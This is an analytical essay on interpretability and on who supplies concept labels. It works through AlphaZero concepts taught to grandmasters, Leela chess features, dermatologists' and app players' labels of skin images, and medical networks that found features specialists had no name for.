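Such a vector is easy to find because v has 16,384 weights and one starting position supplies few inequalities by comparison. Some vector will nearly always fit, even if AlphaZero's choice depended on a detail of that one position, so most of the work is in rejecting candidates.

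### Two filters

The researchers started from positions in AlphaZero's own games where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. That gap is small (the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one), so these positions probably depend on something AlphaZero learned late in its training.

They then tested whether each candidate vector could be taught to a weaker network. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are other positions where AlphaZero's preferred line also scores higher on the vector than a rejected line after every move. As the student, they used the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of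 the candidates.

For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples they show, students trained on a concept's prototypes improved much more on new prototypes of that concept than students trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. Training on prototypes also improved play on random positions more than training on random positions did, so some of what the students learned was evidently general chess skill rather than a particular concept.

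The other filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and found the main directions in which each set of activations varies. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the same number of directions from each set:

novelty = error with the human games' directions − error with AlphaZero's directions.

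They kept a vector only if this difference was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. At these rates, about 24 of 1,000 original candidates would pass the teaching test, and 17 or 18 would pass both tests.

The novelty test looks rather lenient. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so most of them would probably fit those games better than human games, even if grandmasters already knew the ideas.

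### Do AlphaZero's games contain more concepts?

Schut and colleagues offer separate evidence that AlphaZero contains knowledge that people lack. They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games, and calculated the rank of AlphaZero's activations for each set, which is the number of independent directions the activations span. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. In layer 23, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The researchers informally describe rank as a proxy for the number of concepts, and they searched these two layers because the differences there suggested that AlphaZero's games contain something the grandmasters' games don't.

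The layer 19 figures imply that AlphaZero's games span at least 412 directions that the human games don't, about 5% of the human total. This is fair evidence that the two sets of games differ, but weak evidence that people lack some of AlphaZero's concepts. A few pieces in unusual places could be enough to add a direction, so a direction isn't necessarily a concept. The figure for human games is also based on what happened on the board, not on what the players knew. A grandmaster may understand an idea that opponents never allow, and a game may contain an idea that both players missed.

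AlphaZero's games could contain a greater variety of positions. Schut and colleagues argue against this because the rank of the unprocessed input was slightly lower for AlphaZero's games (728 against 730). But both figures are close to 736, the number of combinations of piece, color and square that the rules allow, so nearly any large collection of positions would probably give a similar result. A better check would be to compare the games of club players with those of grandmasters. If the club players' games also had a higher rank, the natural explanation would be that weak players reach strange positions.

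### Four world champions

All four grandmasters in the study were current or former world champions. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, 13 in all, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, the players looked for the best plan on their own. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's continuations. The third phase tested them on new puzzles for the same concepts. Each player therefore saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting repeats. According to the 2023 version of the paper, the phases lasted two hours, one hour and two hours, and a correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong.

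| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

(The 2025 version gives the fourth player's final score as 7 of 15, which would be 47%, but still lists a gain of 6 points.)

The players saw no name or description of any concept and were not told which puzzles belonged together. Teaching by example avoids the problem of missing categories, because it can work even if no language has a word for the idea. Schut and colleagues note that a truly new concept may need a new term.

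Without labels, it's hard to know what the players learned. In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose White's natural move, developing a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated to the same square. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king, which later allowed White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of White's king. The researchers describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive goals, but they concede that it may not be clear exactly what the examples have in common. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying the concept and two of four afterward, and called the idea in the second puzzle useful but "not natural".

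The scores also measure whether players find AlphaZero's move, not whether they recognize the concept. A player could recognize the concept and miscalculate, or find the move for another reason. To test recognition, researchers could ask the same grandmasters to sort new positions by concept, which is what a labeler would have to do.

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) introduced BinProp, a method in which a language model looks for properties that appear in one continuation but not in another and describes them in ordinary language. They scored each explanation by how well it carried over to new positions. Language models that explained moves without BinProp often described superficial features of the board, and BinProp nearly tripled their average score. Its explanations are easier to check than an unnamed vector, but they are limited to words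 the language model already knows.

### How much did the grandmasters learn?

All four players improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers to 24. But if each had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. One player started with no correct answers, so that player couldn't have done worse.

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The usual formula can't give such a small standard error. The changes are whole numbers that add up to 11, and with eight rises and two falls, the standard error is at least 0.32, even if the changes are as uniform as possible. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above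 zero, while the reported figures imply about 7. A gain of 2.7 standard errors would still pass the usual threshold for significance, but if the changes were more uneven, the gain might not pass.

Some of the change could come from differences in difficulty, because the third phase used different puzzles from the first. The researchers divided the puzzles at random, so neither phase had a built-in advantage. But with only four puzzles per concept, one unusually hard puzzle changes the score by 25 percentage points.

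A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. After seeing a dozen solutions in which the obvious move was wrong, a strong player may become suspicious of obvious moves. That would raise scores in the third phase even if the player learned none of the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players already look for surprising ideas and are harder to influence this way.

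When Schut and colleagues taught the concepts to networks, they included a control group of students that learned from random positions in AlphaZero's games. A similar control for people would have a second group study equally surprising AlphaZero moves that belong to other concepts, then take the same test. If both groups improved equally, the grandmasters had probably learned to expect strange moves rather than the concepts they were shown. Schut and colleagues describe their study with grandmasters as a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

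Schut and colleagues suspected that only experts at the frontier of human knowledge could learn these concepts, and thought that other players might need a different kind of teaching. That is a reasonable guess, but the study can't confirm it because no weaker players took part. A club player might learn nothing from a dozen difficult solutions, or might improve just as much because they have fewer habits to overcome.

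### Familiar moves that hide better ones

Strong players have habits that hinder them. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set, and Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet demonstrated it in chess. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) summarizes their experiments and adds a new one.

In one of the earlier experiments, chess experts had to find the fastest checkmate in a position with a familiar mate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. They found the familiar mate and missed the faster one. They reported that they were searching for alternatives, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the mate they had already found. A control group of experts found the faster mate when the researchers changed the position to remove the familiar one, which shows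 that it wasn't too hard for experts to find.

In another experiment, candidate masters, masters and international masters saw a board with a familiar solution as well as the best one. They did only as well as players three standard deviations weaker who saw a version with just the best solution.

Sheridan and Reingold compared 17 experts, with an average Canadian rating of 2223, and 17 novices, who were unrated but active club players. Each had up to three minutes to choose White's best move in four test problems, which were mixed with eight others to disguise the purpose. Each test problem looked like a well-known checkmate, but the checkmate didn't quite work in that position. In one problem, the familiar-looking move was good but not the best, and 8 of the 17 players in each group chose it. In the other three, the familiar-looking move was a blunder, which all the experts and most of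 the novices avoided.

Expertise therefore helped players avoid a bad familiar move but apparently not a merely adequate one. The result for the adequate move comes from a single problem, so the equal numbers may be a coincidence. The other nine experts all found one of the best moves, and experts did better than novices overall. But the experts who settled for the familiar move kept looking at that part of the board, just as the novices did.

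These players were choosing moves, not labeling concepts, so the effect on labels is an inference. A master labeling the most important idea in a position may notice a familiar attack first and stop looking. Other masters may stop at the same attack, so their labels would agree but all omit the better idea. Agreement between experts therefore doesn't show that their labels are complete. Asking about the less familiar idea directly might help, but only if someone has already included it in the list of concepts to ask about.

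Many of the moves AlphaZero prefers contradict what players learn. In one prototype position, most players would continue the attack on a weakened king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdrew the queen to move its pieces to the other side of the board, which was the only plan that kept the advantage. Grandmasters may miss a plan like this because they lack the concept, or because the attack is so natural that they never think to apply a concept they already know. Schut and colleagues lean towards the second kind of explanation, suggesting that people have prior beliefs about which ideas matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero combines known ideas more flexibly. If so, some of the 13 concepts may already be in the human vocabulary.

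### Three players rate the features of a chess network

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of skill, because players of very different strengths judged the same features. The paper studies a version of Leela Chess Zero that plays at grandmaster level without search. The model processes the board as 64 squares, and its layers alternate between exchanging information among squares and processing each square separately.

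The researchers trained a separate sparse model, related to the sparse autoencoder, to imitate each of these steps. Transcoders imitate the processing of single squares, and models called Lorsa imitate the exchange of information between squares. Each model has 16,384 features, of which only 30 are active on any one square. After training, the researchers interpreted the features by examining the positions that activate them most.

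Three players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000 Elo, scored features from 1 to 5 on consistency (how well the activating squares fitted a common theme) and on the complexity of that theme. They also scored ordinary neurons from the network for comparison. The table shows the averages.

| What the players judged | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Lorsa features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
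| Ordinary neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The sparse features clearly made more sense to the players than the neurons did. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers hid which squares contributed to each activation. The Lorsa features might have scored even higher if the players had seen this information.

Lin and colleagues give only these averages, and their appendix doesn't list scores by player either, so the scores can't be compared by skill. An average of 4.15 could mean that all three players gave similar scores, or that the two stronger players averaged 4.9 and 4.6 and the weakest 2.95, which would suggest that understanding the features takes considerable skill. Even separate scores would leave some doubt, because with only one player at each level, a difference in skill can't be distinguished from a difference in taste.

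*Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) used concepts extracted from a chess program to generate chess commentary, which expert players then judged. The paper suggests also evaluating the comments with novices, who are often the audience for commentary.

The low complexity scores suggest that many of Leela's features require little skill to understand. One is active on squares with an opposing knight, which a player rated 1000 would easily recognize. Others are harder, such as a feature for checks that force the loss of a rook or queen. Lin and colleagues wrote a rule for this pattern. The rule held for 71.5% of the feature's activations, but the feature was active in only 11.6% of the cases that fitted the rule. They think low figures like 11.6% arise because the network divides a concept more finely than their rules do. If so, "check that wins a rook or queen" is too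 broad a name, and someone would need to work out what distinguishes the cases where the feature is active.

Lin and colleagues suggest several reasons why some features had no clear interpretation, including errors in the sparse models and features that a single direction can't represent. They also mention "our limited ability to understand board-level characteristics", an unusually frank admission that the people who name features may not know enough about the subject.

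When even the strongest annotator finds no theme in a feature, there may be none, or it may take a stronger player to see it. Examples from Lin and colleagues show why the second is a serious possibility. In one middlegame position, only a knight sacrifice preserves White's advantage. The network gave the sacrifice the highest probability of any move, 42.7%, but the researchers thought that even their strongest annotator might miss it and play a natural developing move. That annotator also lost all five games against the network, which played without search.

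## Skin images labeled by dermatologists and by untrained people

Skin images provide the most direct comparison so far between concept labels from experts and from untrained people. In *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, Kentley, Weber and colleagues (2023) had dermatologists and users of a smartphone app label the same images for the same concepts. They didn't train probes, so their study measures how much the labels differ but not how much concept vectors trained on those labels would differ.

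Dermoscopy means examining the skin through a hand-held magnifying lens with a built-in light. It reveals structures below the outermost layer of skin, and doctors use it to tell harmless moles from melanoma, a dangerous cancer. In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020) summarize the standard definitions of these structures, including four that matter here:

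- A **pigment network** is a grid of connected brown lines. An even grid ("typical") usually indicates a mole. One with uneven color, thickness and spacing ("atypical") can be a sign of melanoma.
- **Globules** are round or oval spots of pigment, larger than dots. They suggest a mole if they are similar and arranged symmetrically, and melanoma if they are irregular.
- **Streaks** are lines that extend outward at the edge of the mole or tumor. Irregularly spaced brown-black streaks suggest melanoma.
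- A **blue-white veil** is a blue patch without visible structure, covered by a whitish haze like ground glass. It is a strong sign of melanoma.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who label images at random will still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two people label 100 images for globules, each says "yes" to 50, and they agree on 80. If they answered at random in the same proportions, both would say "yes" to 25% of the images and "no" to another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

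If each person instead says "yes" to 90 of the images and they again agree on 80, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to −0.11. The same raw agreement can therefore give a respectable kappa or one below chance level, depending on how common the concept is.

### App players and dermatologists

Kentley and colleagues used 248 images that experts had submitted as clear examples of 31 dermoscopic terms. Twenty experts with at least ten years of experience had already labeled the images, with five experts labeling each one. Agreement on most of the 31 terms was low, so the researchers merged the terms into nine broader features and kept the six that seemed reliable enough. For example, "typical" and "atypical" networks both became "network structures".

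The crowd came from DiagnosUs, an app where people compete at labeling medical images. Players saw a tutorial and practiced on images with known answers. A feature counted as present if at least three of the five experts had marked it, and as absent if none had. The researchers discarded the labels of players who got fewer than 83% of the check images right. Between 79 and 111 players worked on each feature, supplying a total of 139,731 labels. Five dermatologists per feature, each with at least five years of experience, then did the same task in the app.

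The table shows the median kappa between pairs of people, and between single players and the majority of the five dermatologists.

| Feature | Two dermatologists | Two players | Player and dermatologists' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Globules | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Lines (including streaks) | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Network structures | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Regression structures (scar-like or peppered areas) | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
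| Vessels | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

For most features, the players matched the dermatologists' majority better than two dermatologists matched each other. A majority vote removes some of the individual dermatologists' errors, which helps explain this result. Players and dermatologists also tended to find the same features difficult.

The result is weaker evidence against the value of expertise than the title suggests. Of the 190 players who gave their background, 72 were medical students and 23 were doctors, including two dermatologists. The players had also practiced on experts' answers. Depending on the feature, 60% to 88% of the 248 images had a known answer, and the reported kappas cover both these and the ambiguous images. In an earlier task on the same app, described in *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, the players who did best on the images with known answers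 won daily prizes of up to $40. The result suggests that motivated people, many with some medical education, can learn to apply six broad categories to good pictures.

Players agreed closely with each other on vessels, but many of them must have made the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, the kappa between two players would be roughly the product of each player's kappa with the correct answer. With the dermatologists' majority as the correct answer, that product is 0.73 × 0.73, or about 0.53. The actual kappa between players was 0.80. For the other five features, players agreed with each other about as much as this rule predicts, or less.

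Kentley and colleagues point out that the tutorial left out several of the six types of vessel. Adding more players wouldn't help, just as adding more crowd workers didn't help when they confused the same bird species. A probe trained on the players' labels would probably miss the same types of vessel, and would still score well if other players supplied the test labels.

The players also never had to decide whether a network was typical or atypical, or whether globules were regular or irregular, which are distinctions that separate moles from melanomas. Kentley and colleagues acknowledge that labels for only six broad features may limit how useful a diagnostic tool could be.

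### Unskilled labelers or unclear terms?

Dermatologists disagree a great deal about the finer distinctions. In *Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma*, Carrera, Marchetti and colleagues (2016) collected labels for 477 moles and melanomas from 130 people, 73 of them dermatologists and nearly all regular users of dermoscopy. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.34 for blue-white veil, 0.21 for both streaks and atypical network, and 0.11 for irregular brown globules.

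These values are lower than those of Kentley and colleagues' players, but that doesn't mean the players were better labelers. Many of Carrera and colleagues' images were hard to diagnose, and their participants had to judge whether a structure was atypical.

Such low agreement limits what a probe can achieve. Suppose labelers' errors are random and independent, and each person marks about the right number of images. By the label-error formula, a perfect probe tested on one person's labels would then have an AUC of

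0.5 + 0.5 × √kappa.

If we treat Carrera and colleagues' figures as kappas, the ceiling is 0.79 for blue-white veil and 0.73 for atypical network.

Carrera and colleagues offer several explanations for the disagreement. Participants may have lacked training or used different definitions, and some criteria may take more skill than others. Participants may also have formed an overall impression of the diagnosis and then marked the criteria that fit it. Some criteria may also be unreliable.

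Lack of skill can't be the whole explanation, because experts also disagree. *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features* (Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues, 2024) reports the full results for the 20 experts whose labels Kentley and colleagues started from. Even on images submitted as clear examples of a term, agreement was excellent for only 8 of the 31 terms. This count uses Gwet's AC, which corrects for chance agreement and works better than ordinary kappa for very common features. In images chosen to show "peppering" (fine gray-blue dots), the experts agreed about it 92% of the time, yet ordinary kappa was −0.04, as in the second example above, while Gwet's AC was 0.91.

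The experts often saw the same structure but disagreed about which adjective described it. On the images chosen to show some kind of network, they all agreed that one was present. But on the images submitted as examples of a "broadened" network, they agreed on that term only 38% of the time. In 31 cases, the area that one expert marked as "regular globules" largely overlapped with the area another marked as "irregular globules", although the first term suggests a mole and the second a melanoma.

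In the Consensus Net Meeting on Dermoscopy, an online study from 2003, 40 experienced readers evaluated 108 skin lesions. They agreed poorly with each other on most criteria, but each reader agreed well with their own earlier answers. Readers who were guessing or couldn't see the structures would also have contradicted themselves, so much of the disagreement seems to come from readers consistently applying their own definitions.

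Explicit rules may reduce this problem. In *Classifying dermoscopic patterns of naevi in a case-control study of melanoma*, McWhirter, Duffy and colleagues (2017) found high agreement when people sorted moles by fixed rules about their appearance, though a mole's overall pattern is probably easier to judge than its fine structure. Neither more training nor a better definition would solve the problem when the image lacks the necessary information. For example, a globule is supposed to be more than 0.1 mm wide, which Kentley and colleagues note is hard to judge in an image without a scale.

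Personal definitions are especially troublesome when one person labels a whole dataset, because a probe could learn that dermatologist's own idea of "irregular".

### A checklist as the list of concepts

Researchers who explain skin classifiers often use Derm7pt, a collection of 1,011 cases introduced by Kawahara, Daneshvar and colleagues (2018) in *7-Point Checklist and Skin Lesion Classification using Multi-Task Multi-Modal Neural Nets*. Its seven criteria come from a checklist for diagnosing melanoma. According to *The Many Roles of Dermoscopy in Melanoma Detection*, an atypical network, a blue-white veil and atypical vessels count two points each, while irregular streaks, irregular dots or globules, irregular pigmentation and regression structures count one each. A total of three or more indicates melanoma.

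The list of seven criteria therefore contains what doctors found useful for one decision, and it is old. Carrera and colleagues noted that nobody had significantly revised any of the common checklists to include newer signs, such as shiny white structures. In their data, the criterion most strongly associated with melanoma was marked "architectural disorder", a judgment of how chaotic the whole lesion looks. It isn't on the list, although people agreed on it better (0.43) than on most individual structures. Derm7pt also lacks images of dark skin.

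Lucieri and colleagues trained probes on one layer of an existing network that distinguished moles, melanomas and seborrheic keratoses (harmless growths). They used images from Derm7pt and from PH², a smaller collection of 200 dermoscopic images. With Derm7pt, every probe was significantly more accurate than probes trained on random labels. With PH², many probes performed close to chance, which the researchers attributed to the small number of positive examples.

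Lucieri and colleagues then measured how often a small shift along each concept vector would raise the neural network's score for a diagnosis. Shifts toward typical pigment networks, regular streaks, and regular dots and globules tended to raise the score for "mole". Shifts toward irregular versions of these features, along with regression structures and blue-white veils, tended to raise the score for "melanoma". They concluded that the neural network uses the same concepts as dermatologists, and uses them correctly.

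Another possible explanation is that a probe for "irregular streaks" might learn what melanomas look like, since irregular streaks occur more often in melanomas. Shifting the activations along that vector would then favor "melanoma" even if the network didn't use streaks. If dermatologists choose criteria to fit their overall impression, as Carrera and colleagues suspected, the labels would tie streaks more closely to melanoma. The comparison with random labels can't rule out this explanation. A better test would train the probe only on melanomas, some with irregular streaks and some without, so that it couldn't use the diagnosis to predict the label.

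The labels may also lack a category. The vector for "atypical network" favored seborrheic keratosis, a growth that can have network-like structures. Lucieri and colleagues suggested that the neural network might treat these structures as atypical pigment networks. They had labels for only two kinds of pigment network and had left the 45 seborrheic keratoses in Derm7pt out of the probes' training data, so they couldn't test whether the neural network represents these structures separately.

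### A broader list from dermatologists

Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) created *SkinCon* to cover many skin diseases instead of one. Before looking at the images, two dermatologists chose 48 terms with the help of a widely used textbook. The terms describe what a doctor sees without a dermatoscope, such as "plaque" (a broad raised area), "scale", "ulcer" and "erythema" (redness). One dermatologist then labeled 3,230 photographs from online atlases and 656 from the Diverse Dermatology Images collection.

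When other dermatologists independently labeled some of the photographs, they agreed with the original labels 92% of the time for the atlas photographs and 94% for the others. These percentages overstate the agreement, because most of the 48 terms don't apply to any given photograph. The published counts average about three terms per photograph in the atlas set and two and a half in the other, so someone who marked nothing would agree with about 94% of the labels. If the percentages cover all 48 yes/no answers and the other dermatologists marked terms about as often as the original labelers, then kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.34 for the atlas photographs and 0.40 for the others.

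In another check, a dermatologist accepted 97.6% of the original labels in a sample. But the reviewer saw only the terms the first dermatologist had marked, so the check couldn't find omissions.

Much of SkinCon's long list of terms is unusable for probing. Only 22 terms have at least 50 atlas photographs, the minimum Daneshjou and colleagues required for their probes. "Burrow" and "gray" have five each. The list also leaves out dermoscopic structures such as networks and globules, which ordinary photographs rarely show clearly. Some definitions depend on size, which is hard to judge from a photograph. For example, a flat spot is called a "macule" if it is under 1 cm and a "patch" if it is larger.

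Coverage of darker skin is better than in Derm7pt but still uneven. Dark brown or black skin appears in about 13% of the sampled atlas photographs and in 32% of the Diverse Dermatology Images. The most common atlas label is "erythema" (redness), which is harder to see on dark skin, so labelers may systematically miss it more often there. The published counts don't break the terms down by skin tone, so they can't show whether this happened.

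Daneshjou and colleagues also used the 22 common terms to turn an existing cancer classifier into a concept bottleneck model. On the Diverse Dermatology Images, the new model's AUC was 0.64, compared with 0.60 for the original. For dark brown and black skin, its AUC was only 0.54, but the original's was 0.53, so the vocabulary probably wasn't the main problem.

### Labels taken from medical texts

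Another approach is to learn concepts from what doctors have already written about images. *Fostering transparent medical image AI via an image-text foundation model* (Kim, Gadgil and colleagues, 2023) describes MONET, a model trained on 105,550 skin images and their accompanying text from medical articles and textbooks. Like CLIP, MONET scores how well an image matches a phrase, so nobody has to label images for each concept.

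The 2023 preprint reported that MONET labeled concepts more accurately than models trained on dermatologists' labels, and board-certified dermatologists verified its results. The Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024), a university account of the version published in *Nature Medicine*, describes MONET as "comparable" to those models. Either result is impressive for a method that needs no concept labels. But the accuracy of dermatologists' labels limits what any score against them can show, as it does for a probe, and a model could also score close to that limit by sharing the dermatologists' habits.

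MONET can score phrases that aren't on any medical checklist. When the researchers used it to examine over 70,000 dermoscopic images, they found that lesions photographed with an orange sticker were mostly benign, possibly because doctors often used the stickers on children. A classifier could learn to rely on the stickers, and neither Derm7pt nor SkinCon has a label for them.

Still, MONET learned to link words to images from what medical authors wrote. It uses their terms and presumably has their omissions, since an author who describes a tumor's blue-white veil may not mention its ordinary brown color. If authors use "irregular" in conflicting ways, MONET learns a mixture of their definitions. It also can't be expected to recognize a pattern that nobody has described.

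More recent work tries to make such text more consistent. HKUST (2026) describes how the developers of ConceptCLIP, a model for many kinds of medical image, converted the terms in captions to standard entries in a large medical dictionary. Merging synonyms in this way would have prevented the separate labels for "eye" and "me" in Go. The conversion doesn't restore anything the caption left out, and it would lose any description without a dictionary entry. *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models* (2026) creates artificial notes for skin images that came without text, so the vocabulary depends on whatever produces the notes.

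In *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* (2025), four image-text models, including MONET, use MONET's concept list, so differences between them can't come from the vocabulary. A fifth, ExpLICD, uses its own list, which medical experts or a language model compiled. Any difference between ExpLICD and the others could come from the list, the training or both. Researchers could isolate the effect of the label source by running the earlier test for novices and experts on a skin classifier, with labels from dermatologists, app players and MONET for the same terms.

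## Medical images with features that specialists had no name for

Dermatologists have terms for what they see, though they often disagree about how to apply them. In some medical images, networks have found information that specialists had no word for, so even the best available labelers would have left it out. Researchers discovered these cases by training networks to predict facts about the patient, such as reported pain, time of death or recorded sex, which can serve as labels without anyone having to recognize anything in the image.

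*Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* (2020) argues that supervised networks can find only what experts have defined in advance. This is fair for networks trained on experts' readings, but a network trained on patients' pain scores could find features that experts haven't defined, because a pain score doesn't specify anything visible. Such a label applies to the whole image, though, and doesn't show which feature matters, so someone still has to find the feature and describe it.

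### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

Doctors usually measure the severity of knee osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joint, with the Kellgren-Lawrence grade. A radiologist grades an X-ray from 0 to 4, mainly by looking for bone spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. A grade of 2 or more counts as osteoarthritis. Kellgren and Lawrence published the system in 1957 and based it on white British patients.

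Many people with low grades have severe pain, and Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from knee damage that the grade doesn't measure. In 2021, researchers tested the second explanation by training a network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays. They trained and tuned it on 25,049 observations of single knees from 2,877 patients, and tested it on 11,320 observations from 1,295 others.

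On a scale from 0 to 100, the average scores of Black and other patients differed by 10.6 points. The researchers then fitted

pain = a + b × group + c × severity,

where b is the gap that remains between patients with equally severe osteoarthritis. With the radiologists' grade as the measure of severity, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of it. With the network's score, the gap fell to 6.1 points, a reduction of 43%. Neither measure predicts an individual's pain well. The network's score explained 16% of the variation in pain and the grade 10%.

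A probe for the grade would have missed this. It would probably have scored well, because the researchers also trained the network to predict the grade and 18 other readings by radiologists. The training error was

(error in pain)² + λ × sum of (error in each reading)²,

where λ sets how much the readings count. A researcher who probed the network might have concluded that it judges knees as radiologists do. But even a perfect probe for the grade only reproduces the grade, which leaves 91% of the gap unexplained. More careful radiologists wouldn't have helped much either, since the main problem was a missing category and not label errors.

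Even probes for all 19 readings might have missed part of what the network used to predict pain. Together the readings explained 73% of the variation in the network's score, but the score predicted pain just as strongly after the researchers controlled for them. The network may still have used familiar signs that nobody had recorded, because radiologists had made most of the 18 extra readings only for people who reached grade 2 in at least one knee. The researchers assumed that everyone else had none of these signs, so a small bone spur in one of those people would have been counted as absent. Unrecorded signs are less likely to be the whole explanation, though, because where MRI scans were available, radiologists' readings of them accounted for only 2% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's score accounted for 52%.

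Labels from patients also have limits, which depend on who the patients are. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Networks trained on racially mixed groups of the same size accounted for an average of 4.9 times as much as the grade.

The researchers couldn't determine which features of the knee the network was using. A heat map highlighted the area around the joint but didn't show what the network was detecting there. Without a description of a feature, nobody can label it, train a probe for it or teach it to a radiologist.

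### A tissue pattern that pathologists learned to score

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, got further with microscope slides of bowel tumors. They developed their network on 3,652 cases from a hospital in Graz, Austria. A separate model, trained on pathologists' outlines, located the tumor, but the network's only labels were whether and when patients had died of the disease. In new patients from the same hospital, its AUC for predicting five-year survival was about 0.7. Known factors such as age, tumor stage and grade explained only 18% of the variation in its risk scores.

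To explain more of this variation, the researchers used another network, which measures how similar two images look, to sort small patches of tissue into 200 clusters. The amounts of each cluster in a patient's tumor explained 73% to 80% of the variation in risk scores, and ten of the clusters were enough to explain about 60%. The clusters therefore predict the risk scores, but the survival network may not distinguish the same 200 patterns, since a different network produced them.

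Three pathologists then described typical patches from the ten clusters. The cluster with the highest risk scores showed small groups of abnormal cancer cells next to fat (adipose tissue), so the researchers named it the tumor adipose feature. Its patches had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next-highest cluster and 1.03 for tissue where cancer had invaded lymph or blood vessels, a known danger sign.

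Two pathologists and three non-pathologists tried to recognize the feature in 200 patches. The pathologists matched the machine's clusters 87.0% and 90.5% of the time, and the non-pathologists 90.0% to 95.5%. Recognizing the pattern evidently didn't require a pathologist's training once someone had pointed it out.

The pathologists agreed with each other on 93.5% of the patches, more often than either agreed with the clusters. If that figure covers the same 200 patches, both must have disagreed with the clusters on the same 16. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have shared only two or three. The pathologists therefore seem to have learned a slightly different concept from the one the clusters contained.

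In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) tested whether pathologists could use the feature in ordinary work. Two pathologists in Monza, Italy, with 8 and 12 years of experience in this specialty, studied example patches and practiced on archived cases. Then they independently examined glass slides from 258 patients under a microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes. They scored the feature as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread.

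The two pathologists gave the same score in 72% of cases and agreed 90% of the time on whether the feature was widespread. The kappa for "widespread" was 0.69, which is higher than the kappa between two dermatologists for most of the skin features that Kentley and colleagues tested, and well above the 0.23 to 0.28 that L'Imperio and colleagues cite for invasion of lymph or blood vessels. But the two pathologists worked at the same institution and had trained together, so pathologists without that shared background might agree less.

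At any given time, patients with the widespread feature were dying at 1.87 times the rate of patients without it, after adjusting for tumor stage (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). Smaller amounts made no apparent difference, with ratios of 0.91 and 1.00. For deaths from the cancer, the ratio for the widespread feature was 2.29, but there were only 36 such deaths and the interval ran from 1.09 to 4.70. The main planned analysis, which combined "several places" with "widespread", found a clear difference in overall survival but not in deaths from the cancer.

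Google's own account of the work, *Learning from deep learning* (2023), calls this the first demonstration, to the company's knowledge, that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. But pathologists in Germany had independently described almost the same feature in 2021. They looked for places at the edge of the tumor where cancer cells touch fat cells, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between, and called them Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas, or SARIFA.

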